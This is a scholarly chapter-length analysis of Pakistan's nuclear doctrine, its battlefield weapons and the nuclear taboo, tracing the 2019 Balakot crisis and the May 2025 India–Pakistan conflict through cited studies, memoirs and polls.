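The policy Kidwai was praising grew out of a change in Indian planning. In 2002 India had mobilised so slowly that Pakistan was ready before India could strike. From 2004 the Indian army worked on a faster plan that became known as Cold Start. As Kidwai described it, eight or nine brigades, about 32,000 to 36,000 troops, would enter Pakistan at several points within two to four days. India would seize a shallow strip of land and return it in exchange for wanted militants, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas*.

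Cold Start exploited a weakness in the thresholds of 2002. If Pakistan's only nuclear option was to destroy Indian cities, using it would mean losing its own cities in return, and no one would expect Pakistan to accept that over a strip of farmland. India could therefore fight a short war and stop before it had taken "a large part" of Pakistan's territory.

Pakistan responded by developing a battlefield nuclear weapon, the Nasr missile, and announced its first successful test in April 2011. The missile is fired from a truck that now carries four. Its range was 60 kilometres, later extended to 70, which is too short to reach strategic targets inside India, so Kristensen and colleagues conclude that Pakistan intends it solely for use against invading troops. The reasoning is that a threat to launch a small nuclear strike on an invading column, probably on Pakistani soil, is more credible than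 a threat to destroy Delhi. In 2002 Kidwai told his Italian visitors that nuclear artillery was not part of Pakistan's programme. In 2015 he said that battlefield nuclear weapons had "blocked the avenues for serious military operations by the other side".

The idea of battlefield use was much older than the missile. *Searching for Method in the Madness* (Nayyar and Mian, 2015) traces it to 1958, when Pakistan's military ruler, Ayub Khan, was reading British articles on limited nuclear war. By the mid-1990s Pakistani pilots had practised low-level bombing runs that would suit a battlefield.

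Pakistan calls the resulting policy full-spectrum deterrence. Under it, Pakistan keeps nuclear options against every level of Indian attack, including limited conventional ones. In a 2023 speech Kidwai said that Pakistan had strategic, operational and tactical weapons, with ranges "from zero meters to 2750 kilometers", and could target cities, nuclear forces or troops. The policy is meant to raise India's estimate of *r*, the chance in the earlier numerical example that a general war turns nuclear, so that even a shallow invasion seems too risky. Kristensen and colleagues cite a study which found that Pakistan had to some extent copied NATO's Cold War strategy without necessarily understanding how it would work.

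India's promise of massive retaliation is a problem for this plan. If India means it, a small strike on a tank column would bring on the destruction that the small weapon was supposed to avoid. Kidwai responded by threatening worse, saying that if deterrence failed, "some kind of a mad doctrine will come into play".

Pakistani officials believe the policy has succeeded. In *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia* (2026), Zamir Akram, a former ambassador, argues that it has effectively countered Cold Start, since India kept to limited strikes in 2019 and 2025. An article in South Asian Voices also defends the Nasr missile, calling it a "crisis-manager" that denies India space for limited war. But Nayyar and Mian cite an American embassy cable of February 2010 in which several very senior Indian officials said they had never endorsed Cold Start. That was more than a year before the Nasr's first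 test, so the missile cannot be given all the credit for preventing an invasion that India's political leaders may never have wanted.

### How many weapons would stop a tank attack?

Nayyar and Mian, both physicists, calculated what one nuclear weapon would do to an advancing tank formation. They assumed that it exploded 400 metres above the tanks, which were about 100 metres apart. The first three columns below give their figures. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the number of weapons needed to destroy 500 tanks, half of a force of 1,000, if every weapon works and no two hit the same tanks.

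| Yield (kilotons) | Tanks destroyed by blast | Tanks disabled by radiation | Weapons needed to destroy 500 tanks by blast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 64 | 360 | 8 |
| 10 | 48 | 290 | 11 |
| 5 | 32 | 190 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 50 |

The Nasr's warhead probably has a yield between a fraction of a kiloton and a few kilotons, which puts it near the bottom of the table. Mian (2022) reports in *Pakistan* that, with yields this low, Pakistan would need "many tens" of Nasr missiles to destroy a significant fraction of the 1,000 or so tanks India might send.

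The result depends heavily on the spacing between tanks. Doubling it to 200 metres spreads them over four times the area, so each weapon destroys about a quarter as many, and the number of one-kiloton weapons needed rises from 50 to 200. An Indian commander who expected a nuclear attack would presumably spread out the tanks. CAPS (2023), a commentary from an Indian air-power research centre, quotes a Pakistani strategist who concedes that low-yield weapons would have an "inconsequential" effect on well-dispersed tanks.

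The radiation column gives the critics less support. Radiation from a one-kiloton weapon would disable the crews of 110 tanks, so five weapons could put half the force out of action. Much depends on how quickly the crews would fall ill, since people who have received a fatal dose may be able to fight on for hours. Even so, an army whose crews were dying of radiation sickness would not advance far. Nayyar and Mian are right that small weapons would destroy few tanks, but those weapons might still stop an attack.

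Pakistan's limited supply of plutonium was another obstacle. The Nasr is so narrow that its warhead might need about twice the usual 4 to 5 kilograms. In 2014 Pakistan had 150 to 200 kilograms, enough for 15 to 25 such warheads if it used the entire stock. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 580 kilograms for the start of 2024, enough for 58 to 72. Pakistan could now build the "many tens" that Mian mentions, but only by putting most of its plutonium into weapons for one kind of battle. It has about 170 warheads and needs a large share of them to deter attacks on its cities.

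Sankaran (2014), in *Destroying Pakistan to deter India*, argues that using the Nasr against an Indian column inside Pakistan would kill and injure so many Pakistanis that it would defeat its own purpose. He thinks the value of Pakistan's nuclear weapons comes from threatening Indian cities and garrisons.

Nayyar and Mian suggest that using a few battlefield weapons could serve as a warning shot before an attack on larger targets, or could draw in foreign governments to stop the war. The second would be a catalytic strategy that went beyond threats to actual nuclear use. Pakistan would break the norm against using nuclear weapons so that other governments would rush to defend what was left of it.

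### Who decides

Since 2000 the formal decision has belonged to the National Command Authority. As Mian described it in 2022, the authority had four civilian members (the prime minister, who chaired it, and three ministers) and five military members (the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, the heads of the three services and the director of the Strategic Plans Division). That division, which Kidwai used to head, guards the weapons, plans their use and passes on the orders.

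Kidwai told his Italian visitors that 99 percent of nuclear decisions belonged to the head of government and that there were no plans to delegate them. This was a weak guarantee of civilian control, because General Musharraf was in charge at the time. Kidwai also said that any procedure involving the weapons required three people to agree. A former head of Pakistan's missile complex said in 2013 that technicians stored each warhead in three or four parts at different places and would assemble it only "at the eleventh hour".

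Battlefield weapons make these arrangements harder to maintain. Mian doubts that warheads small enough for them can be kept in parts as easily as those of larger missiles. Army launchers would have to move close to the border, where India could destroy them. Nayyar and Mian imagine a corps commander who is losing a battle and asks the National Command Authority for permission to fire. Generals far from the front would then have to decide quickly, relying on an officer with strong reason to exaggerate, unless they had already given him the authority to fire.

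In November 2025 Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment concentrated control further. It abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs and made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also chief of defence forces, with authority over the navy and air force. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) reports that he also gained full command over the Strategic Plans Division. A new Commander of the National Strategic Command, always an army general, oversees the nuclear forces of all three services. The prime minister appoints this commander on the army chief's recommendation, and the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, notes that the commander reports through the army's chain of command.

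General Syed Aamer Raza is the first to hold the post. The prime minister named him on 24 July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). Three days later, the newspaper's *General Syed Aamer Raza assumes office* (2026) reported that he had taken up his duties and met Munir.

An article in South Asian Voices welcomes the reform because a single chain of command should reduce the risk that confusion between rival services leads to escalation. That is plausible, but a single chain also leaves fewer people who could object to an order. The amendment gives even more influence to an officer who, unlike Eisenhower, does not face voters and, according to the EUAA, now has lifelong immunity from prosecution.

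### A president contradicts the army

Asif Ali Zardari became president in 2008, after Musharraf's fall. That November he told an Indian newspaper that Pakistan "will not be the first country ever to use" nuclear weapons, and that he had always been against the very concept of them. Tannenwald finds it hard to imagine a clearer expression of the taboo. Kristensen and colleagues quote a vaguer answer, that he was "against nuclear warfare altogether", which others took as a promise. The army quickly made clear that he had no authority to change nuclear policy, and Pakistan did not adopt the pledge.

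Tannenwald argues that Zardari was doing more than trying to please Western and Indian audiences, because his remark got him into trouble with his own generals. He returned to the theme in 2016, after leaving office, when he told an interviewer that nuclear weapons "are no joke". He is the best example of a Pakistani leader who may have believed in the norm, but his experience shows that this belief had little influence on nuclear decisions.

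The army's reaction is harder to interpret. Pakistan's strategy depends on India fearing first use, so even officers who thought nuclear use was wrong would have objected. The reaction is therefore not evidence that the army's officers would find first use easy.

### How weak is the taboo in Pakistan?

Researchers who have looked for the taboo in Pakistan have mostly found little of it. In *The Nuclear Taboo and Non-Western Regional Powers*, a study of India, Iran and Pakistan for the US Navy, Malley, Kapur and colleagues (2016) found weak support for the norm, "especially in Pakistan". Tannenwald agrees and gives several reasons: soldiers control the weapons, civilians barely supervise them, there is no arms control with India, and the public knows little about what nuclear weapons do.

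The chapter on Pakistan in the same navy study is less pessimistic than the study's general finding. According to Tannenwald, it concluded that Pakistani leaders value the norm and would be unlikely to break it "absent a threat it sees as existential". Feroz Khan, who co-wrote the chapter, used to direct arms control at the Strategic Plans Division, which gives him inside knowledge and perhaps some loyalty to his former colleagues. His view matches what Musharraf and Kidwai said in 2002. But it leaves open what the generals would consider an existential threat, and the Nasr missile suggests that a few Indian brigades just inside Pakistan might be enough.

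Pakistani analysts disagree among themselves. Abbasi argues that security, not moral ideas, explains Pakistan's behaviour. In her account, Pakistan relied on alliances until they failed it in the wars of 1965 and 1971, and India's 1974 test then left it no choice. This explains well why Pakistan built the bomb but explains less about whether its leaders would use it, since leaders can acquire a weapon out of fear and still have moral scruples about using it.

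Abdullah thinks Pakistan has shown only temporary restraint, based on military usefulness. She argues that limited nuclear use in self-defence would be ethical, logical and legally justifiable for Pakistan, even though it would break the taboo. She suggests that if India kept calling Pakistan's threats a bluff, Pakistan might explode a weapon in the desert or at sea to prove it was serious. Such a demonstration might kill nobody, but other governments would have to decide whether it ended the tradition of non-use.

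Zafar Jaspal, a professor in Islamabad, claimed after the 2019 crisis that Pakistan's ruling elite "believes in the nuclear taboo" because all-out nuclear war is unthinkable. Tannenwald notes that this wording doesn't rule out using small nuclear weapons. Abdullah points out that Jaspal has also written about how Pakistan could deliver a nuclear attack with strike aircraft and cruise missiles.

The best recent sign of restraint is Pakistan's investment in conventional missiles. After the 2025 conflict, it created an Army Rocket Force Command to strike deep into India with them, and the article in South Asian Voices describes a shift away from reliance on battlefield nuclear weapons. Akram explains that Pakistan is keeping its conventional rockets separate from its nuclear missiles so that India does not mistake one for the other. Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar, writes in *Stability under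 Pressure* (2026) that deterrence must remain credible without every crisis "sliding prematurely to nuclear rhetoric".

If the shift continues, Pakistan will be less likely to use a nuclear weapon early in a war. But military interest can explain the shift without the tradition of non-use. The Nasr was poorly suited to countering air strikes and drones, and conventional rockets give the generals weapons they can use.

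### The Gallup polls of March 2019

Gallup Pakistan polled the public about nuclear war shortly after the air strikes of February 2019. Tannenwald reports that 60 percent opposed using nuclear weapons first in a conflict with India, 28 percent were in favour, and 12 percent did not know or did not answer. In another poll, 88 percent expected a nuclear war with India to cause tens of millions of casualties or more. People were divided on whether Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if a war required it, with 44 percent saying yes and 41 percent saying no.

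Tannenwald calls these findings remarkable for a country with such strong nuclear nationalism, and thinks the crisis may have moved Pakistanis closer to accepting the nuclear taboo. The polls alone cannot establish that, because the earlier survey she compares them with, from January and February 2018, found support for escalating a crisis but had no question specifically about nuclear weapons. Abdullah considers her reading too optimistic.

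General questions also overstate support for the norm, as the Indian polls showed when pollsters described a specific crisis. Pakistan's 60 percent came from a general question and was already well below the Indian figure. Nearly nine in ten Pakistanis expected a nuclear war to cause tens of millions of casualties, so many of those who opposed first use may have been thinking of Indian retaliation rather than morality.

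## The 2019 Pulwama–Balakot crisis

Pakistan's full-spectrum deterrence is meant to prevent even limited Indian attacks. In February 2019 India bombed a site in Pakistan, outside disputed Kashmir, for the first time since 1971, and Pakistan responded with air strikes the next day. Neither army was losing a war, so neither government had much use for a nuclear weapon, and their restraint is weak evidence that the tradition of non-use binds them. Leaders' statements about nuclear weapons during the crisis and the Indian election that followed are more useful evidence.

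### From the bombing to the pilot's return

On the afternoon of 14 February, Adil Ahmad Dar, a young man from Indian-held Kashmir, drove a car full of explosives into a convoy of paramilitary police in Pulwama district. Counts of the dead range from 40 to 46. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility within hours. Yusuf (2019), in *The Pulwama Crisis*, calls the bombing the deadliest terrorist attack in Kashmir in three decades and says Dar turned to militancy after Indian security forces beat him in 2016.

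Modi, who faced a general election in April and May, blamed Pakistan. Pakistani officials denied any part in the bombing and suggested that India might have staged it. Ajay Bisaria, then India's envoy to Pakistan, writes in his book *Anger Management* that Western diplomats rejected this in private, because Jaish-e-Mohammed had claimed the attack and its leader was in Pakistan. On 19 February Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, offered on television to act on any credible evidence but warned that Pakistan would respond to an attack, according to The News' *How Pak-India war was prevented after Pakistan counter strike, Abhinandan capture* (2025), a timeline based largely on unnamed Pakistani sources.

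Early on 26 February, twelve Indian Mirage 2000 jets entered Pakistani airspace and bombed what India called a Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp at Balakot, in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province. The Indian government described this as a "non-military counter-terrorism strike" that had achieved its objective (Embassy of India in Cairo, *Statement by the Spokesperson on India Pakistan Situation*, 2019). The Indian air force claimed to have killed more than 350 militants, whereas Pakistan said the bombs had landed on an empty hillside.

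The evidence favours Pakistan on this point. Satellite images showed little damage, and India's foreign minister later acknowledged that the strike had killed no Pakistani citizens. The Caravan's *The Balakot Misdirection* (2025), a harsh Indian account of the operation, concludes that the air force missed its targets. Yusuf suggests that India may have wanted to do little damage, expecting Pakistan to recognise the strike as symbolic and let the matter drop.

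Pakistan sent its own aircraft into Indian-held Kashmir in daylight on 27 February. The News reported that Pakistan's leaders had told the air force to photograph five targets and drop its weapons about 500 yards away, to show that it could have hit them. Indian officials describe the raid as an attack on military sites. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman.

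India also says it shot down a Pakistani F-16, but the International Crisis Group (2019), a conflict research organisation, pointed out that India had provided no evidence. Pakistani sources claim that Pakistan shot down two Indian jets, whereas The Caravan reports only one, plus a helicopter that Indian forces shot down by mistake.

That evening Modi's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, spoke on a secure line to Asim Munir, who then ran Pakistan's main intelligence agency and now commands the country's army. According to Reuters, Doval told Munir that the pilot's capture would not stop India's campaign against militants and that India was prepared to escalate. Several accounts describe an Indian threat to fire missiles into Pakistan, though the details differ.

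| Account | The Indian threat | Pakistan's response |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Six missiles | A promise to fire three for every one |
| Bisaria | Nine missiles, according to a message from Pakistan's army | A request that foreign envoys restrain India |
| The News | Missiles aimed at Pakistani air bases, due at 9 p.m. | A promise to fire two for every one |

An Indian official told Reuters that India was not aware of any such threat. Lewis's *Night of Murder* leaves open whether it was a bluff. But Pakistan evidently took the threat seriously. Its foreign secretary interrupted a meeting with the American, British and French ambassadors to read out the army's message about the nine missiles. Around midnight Khan tried to arrange a call with Modi, but Bisaria replied that Modi was not available.

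On 28 February Khan announced in parliament that Pakistan would release the pilot, and said that a threatened missile attack the night before "got defused". Varthaman returned to India on 1 March. Bisaria credits India's coercive diplomacy for the release, while Yusuf and Zeb call it a voluntary gesture that Pakistan's army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, had proposed. Both could be right, since Pakistan had answered the air strike and could stop without looking beaten, but it also had reason to fear what India might do next.

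### How much the nuclear signals meant

Pakistan sent the clearest nuclear signal. At a press conference on 26 February, the army's spokesman, Major General Asif Ghafoor, said that Khan had summoned the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear weapons. Dawn quoted him as adding, "I hope you know what the NCA means and what it constitutes." The authority met the next day but issued no press release. A commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations called the announcement "rattling nuclear sabres", but Yusuf and Zeb regard such meetings as broad gestures of resolve.

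Ghafoor announced the meeting the day before the air battle in which Pakistan captured the pilot, which contradicts Sood's view that Pakistan publicised it to raise the stakes after the capture. Ghafoor was responding to the Balakot strike, and he clearly wanted India and foreign governments to think about nuclear war. But there is no public evidence that the authority ordered any change in the readiness of the weapons, and a government can easily call a meeting and then take no further step.

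The evidence of an Indian signal is weaker. On 17 March, Business Standard reported a navy statement that "nuclear submarines" had moved from an exercise to operational deployment during the crisis. The phrase can mean submarines with nuclear engines or nuclear missiles. News Nation's *Amid tensions, INS Vikramaditya, nuclear submarines deployed in Northern Arabian Sea* named only INS Chakra, an attack submarine that was protecting India's aircraft carrier. But the navy had used the plural, and India had only two nuclear-powered submarines at the time, as The Statesman noted. The other, INS Arihant, was built to carry nuclear missiles.

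In her Stimson Center essay, Tannenwald lists a "possibly armed" submarine among the signs that India raised its nuclear readiness, but adds that nobody has confirmed it. One reason for doubt is that SIPRI listed no deployed Indian warheads until 2026. The navy also published its statement more than two weeks after the pilot's return, too late to influence Pakistan during the crisis.

The conventional operations probably created more nuclear danger than either signal. Twelve Mirage 2000s, one of the aircraft types India has relied on to deliver nuclear bombs, crossed the border at night. Yusuf and Zeb point out that Pakistan could have mistaken the raid for an attempted pre-emptive strike. Pakistan waited until daylight to find out what India had hit.

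The missiles posed a similar problem. Reuters found no suggestion that they carried anything but conventional warheads, and The News reports that Bajwa ordered conventional warheads for Pakistan's missiles. But a government under attack might not have known in time whether the warheads were conventional. Lewis calculates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and that a new Indian missile would reach Islamabad in less than six. He thinks it extremely unlikely that either prime minister would hear of a launch before the missile landed.

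### Pompeo's claim of a near nuclear war

Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later claimed that the two countries had come much closer to nuclear war than people realised. He was in Hanoi for President Trump's talks with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. In his memoir, as quoted by The Wire (2023), Pompeo writes that his Indian counterpart woke him on the night of 27–28 February. The Indian official believed that Pakistan had begun preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike, and said that India was considering its own escalation. Pompeo then reached Bajwa, who denied that Pakistan was doing so and believed that India was preparing its nuclear weapons. By Pompeo's account, American officials needed a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

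It is unclear whom Pompeo spoke to. He refers to his Indian counterpart as "him", but India's foreign minister was a woman, Sushma Swaraj. He also writes that he worked more closely with Doval.

John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, was also in Hanoi and made calls the same night, but he remembers the episode quite differently. ThePrint's *India-Pakistan Balakot tensions were never really a crisis ‘in substance’* quotes his view that the crisis passed after hours of phone calls, perhaps because "there never really had been one". When reporters asked the State Department about Pompeo's book, its spokesman said only that Pompeo was expressing his view as a private citizen, according to Oneindia's *US distances itself from Mike Pompeo's claim*.

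Indian and Pakistani accounts do not support Pompeo either. Bisaria describes 27 February almost hour by hour but does not mention Pakistani nuclear preparations, which he, as an Indian diplomat, would have had good reason to publicise. CISS, a Pakistani research institute, argues that Indian diplomats misinformed the Americans. Yusuf, writing within three months of the crisis, found it "notably devoid of any nuclear signaling" apart from the National Command Authority's meeting.

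Pompeo probably reports fairly what frightened officials told him, but his account is weak evidence of what their armed forces were doing. In the passages The Wire quotes, he cites no American intelligence about nuclear preparations, whereas Riedel did in his account of Kargil. Pompeo also admits that he does not know exactly how close the two countries came to nuclear war.

Sood suspects some exaggeration, but thinks that both governments raised the nuclear danger with American officials and that this led Washington to intervene. If so, India used a version of Pakistan's catalytic strategy, but warned the Americans about Pakistan's weapons instead of its own. According to Pompeo, each government accused the other of preparing a nuclear strike. Both seem to have assumed that Washington would turn against whichever country it thought was preparing to use nuclear weapons. This is modest evidence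 of instrumental observance, since both cared how nuclear preparations would look to an outside power.

### Modi's Diwali remark and the reactions

At the launch of a book edited by Sood on 24 February, two days before the Balakot strike, the former prime minister Manmohan Singh called preserving the nuclear taboo the "most important challenge today". Tannenwald could not establish whether Singh had the crisis in mind, but Singh had also argued for the norm while in office.

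Modi spoke very differently during the election campaign. On 18 April he told a rally that India had called Pakistan's "nuclear bluff" and boasted that India had the "mother of nuclear bombs". Three days later he told another crowd that India was not keeping its nuclear weapons for Diwali, the Hindu festival that many Indians celebrate with fireworks. He also said if Pakistan had not returned the pilot, there would have been "a night of bloodshed". Tannenwald calls his nuclear remarks unprecedented for an Indian prime minister.

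Indian critics replied by invoking the norm. Sushant Singh, deputy editor of the Indian Express, wrote that nuclear weapons had gone unused partly because "it is a taboo to suggest their use". This goes further than the taboo as Tannenwald defines it, which forbids first use but not talk of it. The Coalition for Nuclear Disarmament and Peace, which represents 200 Indian peace groups, condemned the "reckless rhetoric" and warned that any use of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. Shyam Saran, a former foreign secretary, objected to Modi's threatening tone and argued that India's nuclear status demanded responsible leadership. Saran was appealing to reputation. The peace groups probably meant what they said about the harm, since they have campaigned against all nuclear weapons.

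Modi's own remarks were campaign rhetoric, delivered to cheering crowds weeks after the danger had passed. His government did not abandon no first use, although its defence minister cast doubt on the pledge that August. Read literally, Modi was promising to retaliate, which the pledge allows. But he evidently thought that boasting about the bomb would win votes, whereas Eisenhower had expected voters to object. Modi's view fits the polls in which many Indians chose nuclear strikes. He won comfortably, although nobody can say how much the nuclear talk contributed.

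Pakistan's government used Modi's remarks to present itself as the responsible party. Its foreign office said they were "against the norms of being a responsible nuclear state". On 29 April, Ghafoor called nuclear weapons "a weapon of deterrence that should not be mentioned lightly", and in May he said, "No sane country having this capability would talk about using it."

Tannenwald judges this mostly an instrumental effort to contrast Pakistan with Modi, and Ghafoor's record supports her. He had drawn attention to the National Command Authority only three months earlier, and he presented the weapons as a guarantee against conventional war, which is a deterrence argument. Still, he must have expected an audience to approve, perhaps including foreign governments and Pakistanis, most of whom opposed first use in a poll that March.

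Tannenwald suggests that Balakot may have moved India farther from the taboo. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for the opposite shift she sees in Pakistan, because it concerns the prime minister, who would have to authorise nuclear use.

### How each side came to expect a larger fight next time

Both governments interpreted the 2019 crisis in light of an earlier one. When India raided across the Line of Control in September 2016, Pakistan denied that the raids had happened and did not retaliate. Yusuf argues that this encouraged India to expect the same response to Balakot. In a 2018 book, he had warned that another major attack might push Modi to use more force, and that Pakistan would then find it hard to hold back again.

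India's leaders concluded that they could strike Pakistan harder than before and still control escalation. Sood thinks any future Indian government will find it difficult to respond to a terrorist attack with diplomacy alone, partly because other countries increasingly accept military retaliation as self-defence. Lisa Curtis, who handled South Asia at the White House in 2019, told the Stimson Center (2022) that senior American officials made a mistake just after the Pulwama bombing by making statements that sounded like approval for an Indian strike.

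Pakistan's leaders concluded that they must always hit back. In February 2020 Kidwai called the policy "quid pro quo plus", meaning that Pakistan would match a conventional Indian strike and add a little more. This went further than Pakistan's response in 2019, when by its own account it missed on purpose and kept its strikes within Kashmir. Kidwai also claimed that the 2019 response had restored stability and prevented a "new normal". Sood finds this claim self-congratulatory because it ignores the election pressure that had pushed Modi to act.

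Yusuf and Zeb, like Akram, credit full-spectrum deterrence with limiting the conflict, since India sent in no ground troops and fired no missiles. Nuclear weapons may have contributed to that caution. But Pakistan had also promised to fire two or three conventional missiles for each Indian one, and the United States was pressing both sides to stop. Either of these could have restrained India even if it had not feared nuclear war.

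The two lessons are dangerous together, because if India means to strike harder after each attack and Pakistan means to reply with slightly more, neither can easily let the other strike last. In 2019 the captured pilot helped them stop, because Pakistan could return him as a gesture of peace and India could claim to have forced his release. American mediation also helped, but Washington had urged Pakistan not to retaliate for the Indian attack, and Pakistan had launched its air strikes without informing it. Yusuf and Zeb think the experience left Pakistan wondering whether it could still trust the United States to mediate fairly, and more confident that it could manage escalation by itself.

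## The May 2025 India–Pakistan conflict

In the next crisis, from 7 to 10 May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones. Both governments acted on the lessons they had drawn from Balakot. India hit more targets than in 2019, deeper inside Pakistan, and Pakistan answered with more force. On the last night, India struck an air base in the same military district as Pakistan's nuclear planning staff. Neither country used a nuclear weapon. President Trump says he prevented a nuclear war, but specialists from both countries, who agree on little else about the conflict, think neither government was threatening one.

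### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 25 Indians and one Nepali, most of them tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. Witnesses said the attackers had picked out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, a little-known offshoot of Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and then retracted the claim. India blamed Pakistan, which called the killings a false-flag operation and offered to join an investigation. India rejected the offer. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty 2026), a study for the British research group BASIC, draws on interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers. Some of the Indians said they distrusted such offers because Pakistan had failed to act on India's evidence after the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

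India began with non-military measures. On 23 April it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers the two countries share, expelled Pakistani diplomats and closed a border crossing. Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian aircraft and stopped trade. Most observers expected India to attack as well, because it had used force after the last two mass killings in Kashmir.

Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (2025) is the most detailed early account of the fighting. The Stimson Center published it 18 days after the ceasefire, and Clary called it a first rough draft. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India attacked nine sites that it linked to militant groups. Seven were in or near Kashmir. The other two were at Muridke and Bahawalpur, cities in Pakistani Punjab with old ties to Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. India had not struck so deep into Punjab since 1971. According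 to Sood, the attack lasted 25 minutes. India then told Pakistan's director general of military operations that it had spared military targets and would stop unless Pakistan escalated.

Within hours Pakistan had shot down several Indian aircraft, which were flying on their own side of the border. Clary suggests that India's restraint contributed to these losses, since suppressing Pakistan's air defences first would have been safer for Indian pilots but would probably have killed Pakistani soldiers. He and Sood both think the fighting could have ended that day, because India had punished those it saw as the militants' sponsors and Pakistan had retaliated. But Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that shooting down the aircraft was not a sufficient response.

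India said Pakistan sent waves of drones against Indian towns and bases over the next two nights. India responded by attacking air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. Pakistan denied launching any drones, so the radar strikes looked to Pakistanis like a new, unprovoked attack on their second-largest city.

The heaviest exchange came on the night of 9–10 May. Pakistan fired Fatah ballistic missiles, and India appears to have intercepted one near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres from the border. India attacked at least 11 military sites across Pakistan, including the Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi. The blasts there woke people in Islamabad. Clary could not establish which side escalated first that night, and doubts that either government could have been sure whose turn it was to respond.

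In May 2025, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time. It was also the first conflict in which either used drones to do serious damage to the other. But no crewed aircraft crossed the border, and ground forces exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir.

Each government exaggerated what it had done to the other. The table compares their claims with the evidence Clary had gathered by late May 2025.

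| Loss | Government claims | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the strikes of 7 May | Pakistan: 40 civilians, 15 of them children. India: over 100 terrorists | Large numbers of militants unlikely, since Pakistan had warning and was moving people out |
| Indian aircraft | Pakistan: six shot down. India: no figure, but no pilots lost | The Washington Post found three crash sites, and a video appeared to show a fourth |
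| Pakistani aircraft | India: some shot down | None confirmed |
| Pakistani bases | India: 11 sites hit | Satellite images confirm damage at most of the air bases, though not enough to disable them |
| Indian bases | Pakistan: major damage at 15. India: limited damage at four | No clear damage in satellite images |
| Deaths near the Line of Control | No agreed figure | More than 50, perhaps the majority of all deaths |

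Sood reports lower Pakistani claims of 31 civilians killed and five aircraft shot down. Clary puts total deaths at fewer than 200, well below the usual threshold for a war.

The ceasefire came quickly after the attacks on the air bases. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, on the morning of 10 May and offered American help in starting talks. Pakistan's director general of military operations then tried to reach his Indian counterpart, who at first did not take the call. The two agreed on a ceasefire at 3.30 that afternoon, Indian time, and Trump announced it two hours later. Pakistan thanked him, but India insisted that it had settled the matter directly with Pakistan.

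### What alarmed Washington on 9 May

The United States at first stayed out of the conflict. On 8 May, Vice President JD Vance said the war was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he called Modi to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. CNN reported that the administration had received "alarming intelligence" that morning, but did not say what the intelligence was.

The New York Times linked American fears to the strike on Nur Khan, but Clary points out that Vance called at about 9 p.m. Pakistan time, more than five hours before India hit the base. Sood's account has the same problem. In it, reports that Pakistan was scheduling a meeting of its National Command Authority helped to change the American assessment, but those reports appeared only the morning after Vance's call.

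In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal gave another explanation, which McClafferty cites. It reported that American intelligence suggested India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile at Pakistan, and that officials feared the crisis could turn nuclear. This fits the date better, but does not explain why this launch caused more alarm than earlier ones. Debris found in Pakistan indicates that India had already used BrahMos missiles on 7 May, when Washington was still content to watch. Perhaps the difference was the later missile's target, or doubt about its warhead.

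Clary considers two other explanations for the abrupt change in American policy. American agencies may have seen Pakistan preparing its ballistic missiles, though he doubts that conventional missiles alone would have prompted such a sudden change. Or they may have detected a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The United States watches for such changes, and believed it had seen one during the Kargil war. Clary presents this as speculation, and nobody has published evidence for it. If Pakistan did raise its nuclear readiness, it did so without announcing it, perhaps intending only the Americans to notice.

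### Nur Khan and the Kirana Hills rumour

The strike on Nur Khan carried more nuclear danger than anything either government said. The base is part of the Chaklala military cantonment, which also contains the offices of Pakistan's nuclear planners, the Strategic Plans Division, more than a kilometre away. Pakistani officers who heard the explosions at 2:30 a.m. could have thought India was trying to destroy the system for ordering a nuclear strike, and that they had to use their weapons before they lost the ability to.

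India knew what was nearby. At a press conference after the ceasefire, its director general of air operations, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, reminded reporters that "Chaklala is Islamabad". One retired Indian officer told McClafferty that the location was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Other former officers said India had not meant to attack nuclear facilities, which is compatible with the first officer's account. McClafferty considers the strike the conflict's greatest risk of inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act crosses a line the attacker did not know was there. Clary is less worried because hitting a target a few kilometres from a nuclear headquarters is different from trying to hit the headquarters.

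Indian media, citing intercepted communications, reported that Pakistan worried about further attacks on its command system. Clary mentions the report but thinks the available evidence is too limited to show how Pakistan understood the strike.

A story spread online that India had bombed a nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills, near the air base at Sargodha. Its evidence was false reports of a radiation leak and unclear videos of explosions among hills, including at least one video from a different conflict. The Indian air force denied attacking the site, and no reliable evidence supports the story. It appealed to Indians who wanted to believe that their country could disarm Pakistan with conventional weapons.

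A 1988 agreement also forbids India and Pakistan from attacking each other's nuclear installations. Akhtar, in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, and some of McClafferty's interviewees credit it with keeping these sites safe in 2025. The agreement shows that the two countries can keep a specific promise about nuclear danger while fighting. But a government afraid of a nuclear reply would have avoided these targets anyway, and the agreement does not cover air bases that may have nuclear-capable aircraft on or near them, which are a harder problem.

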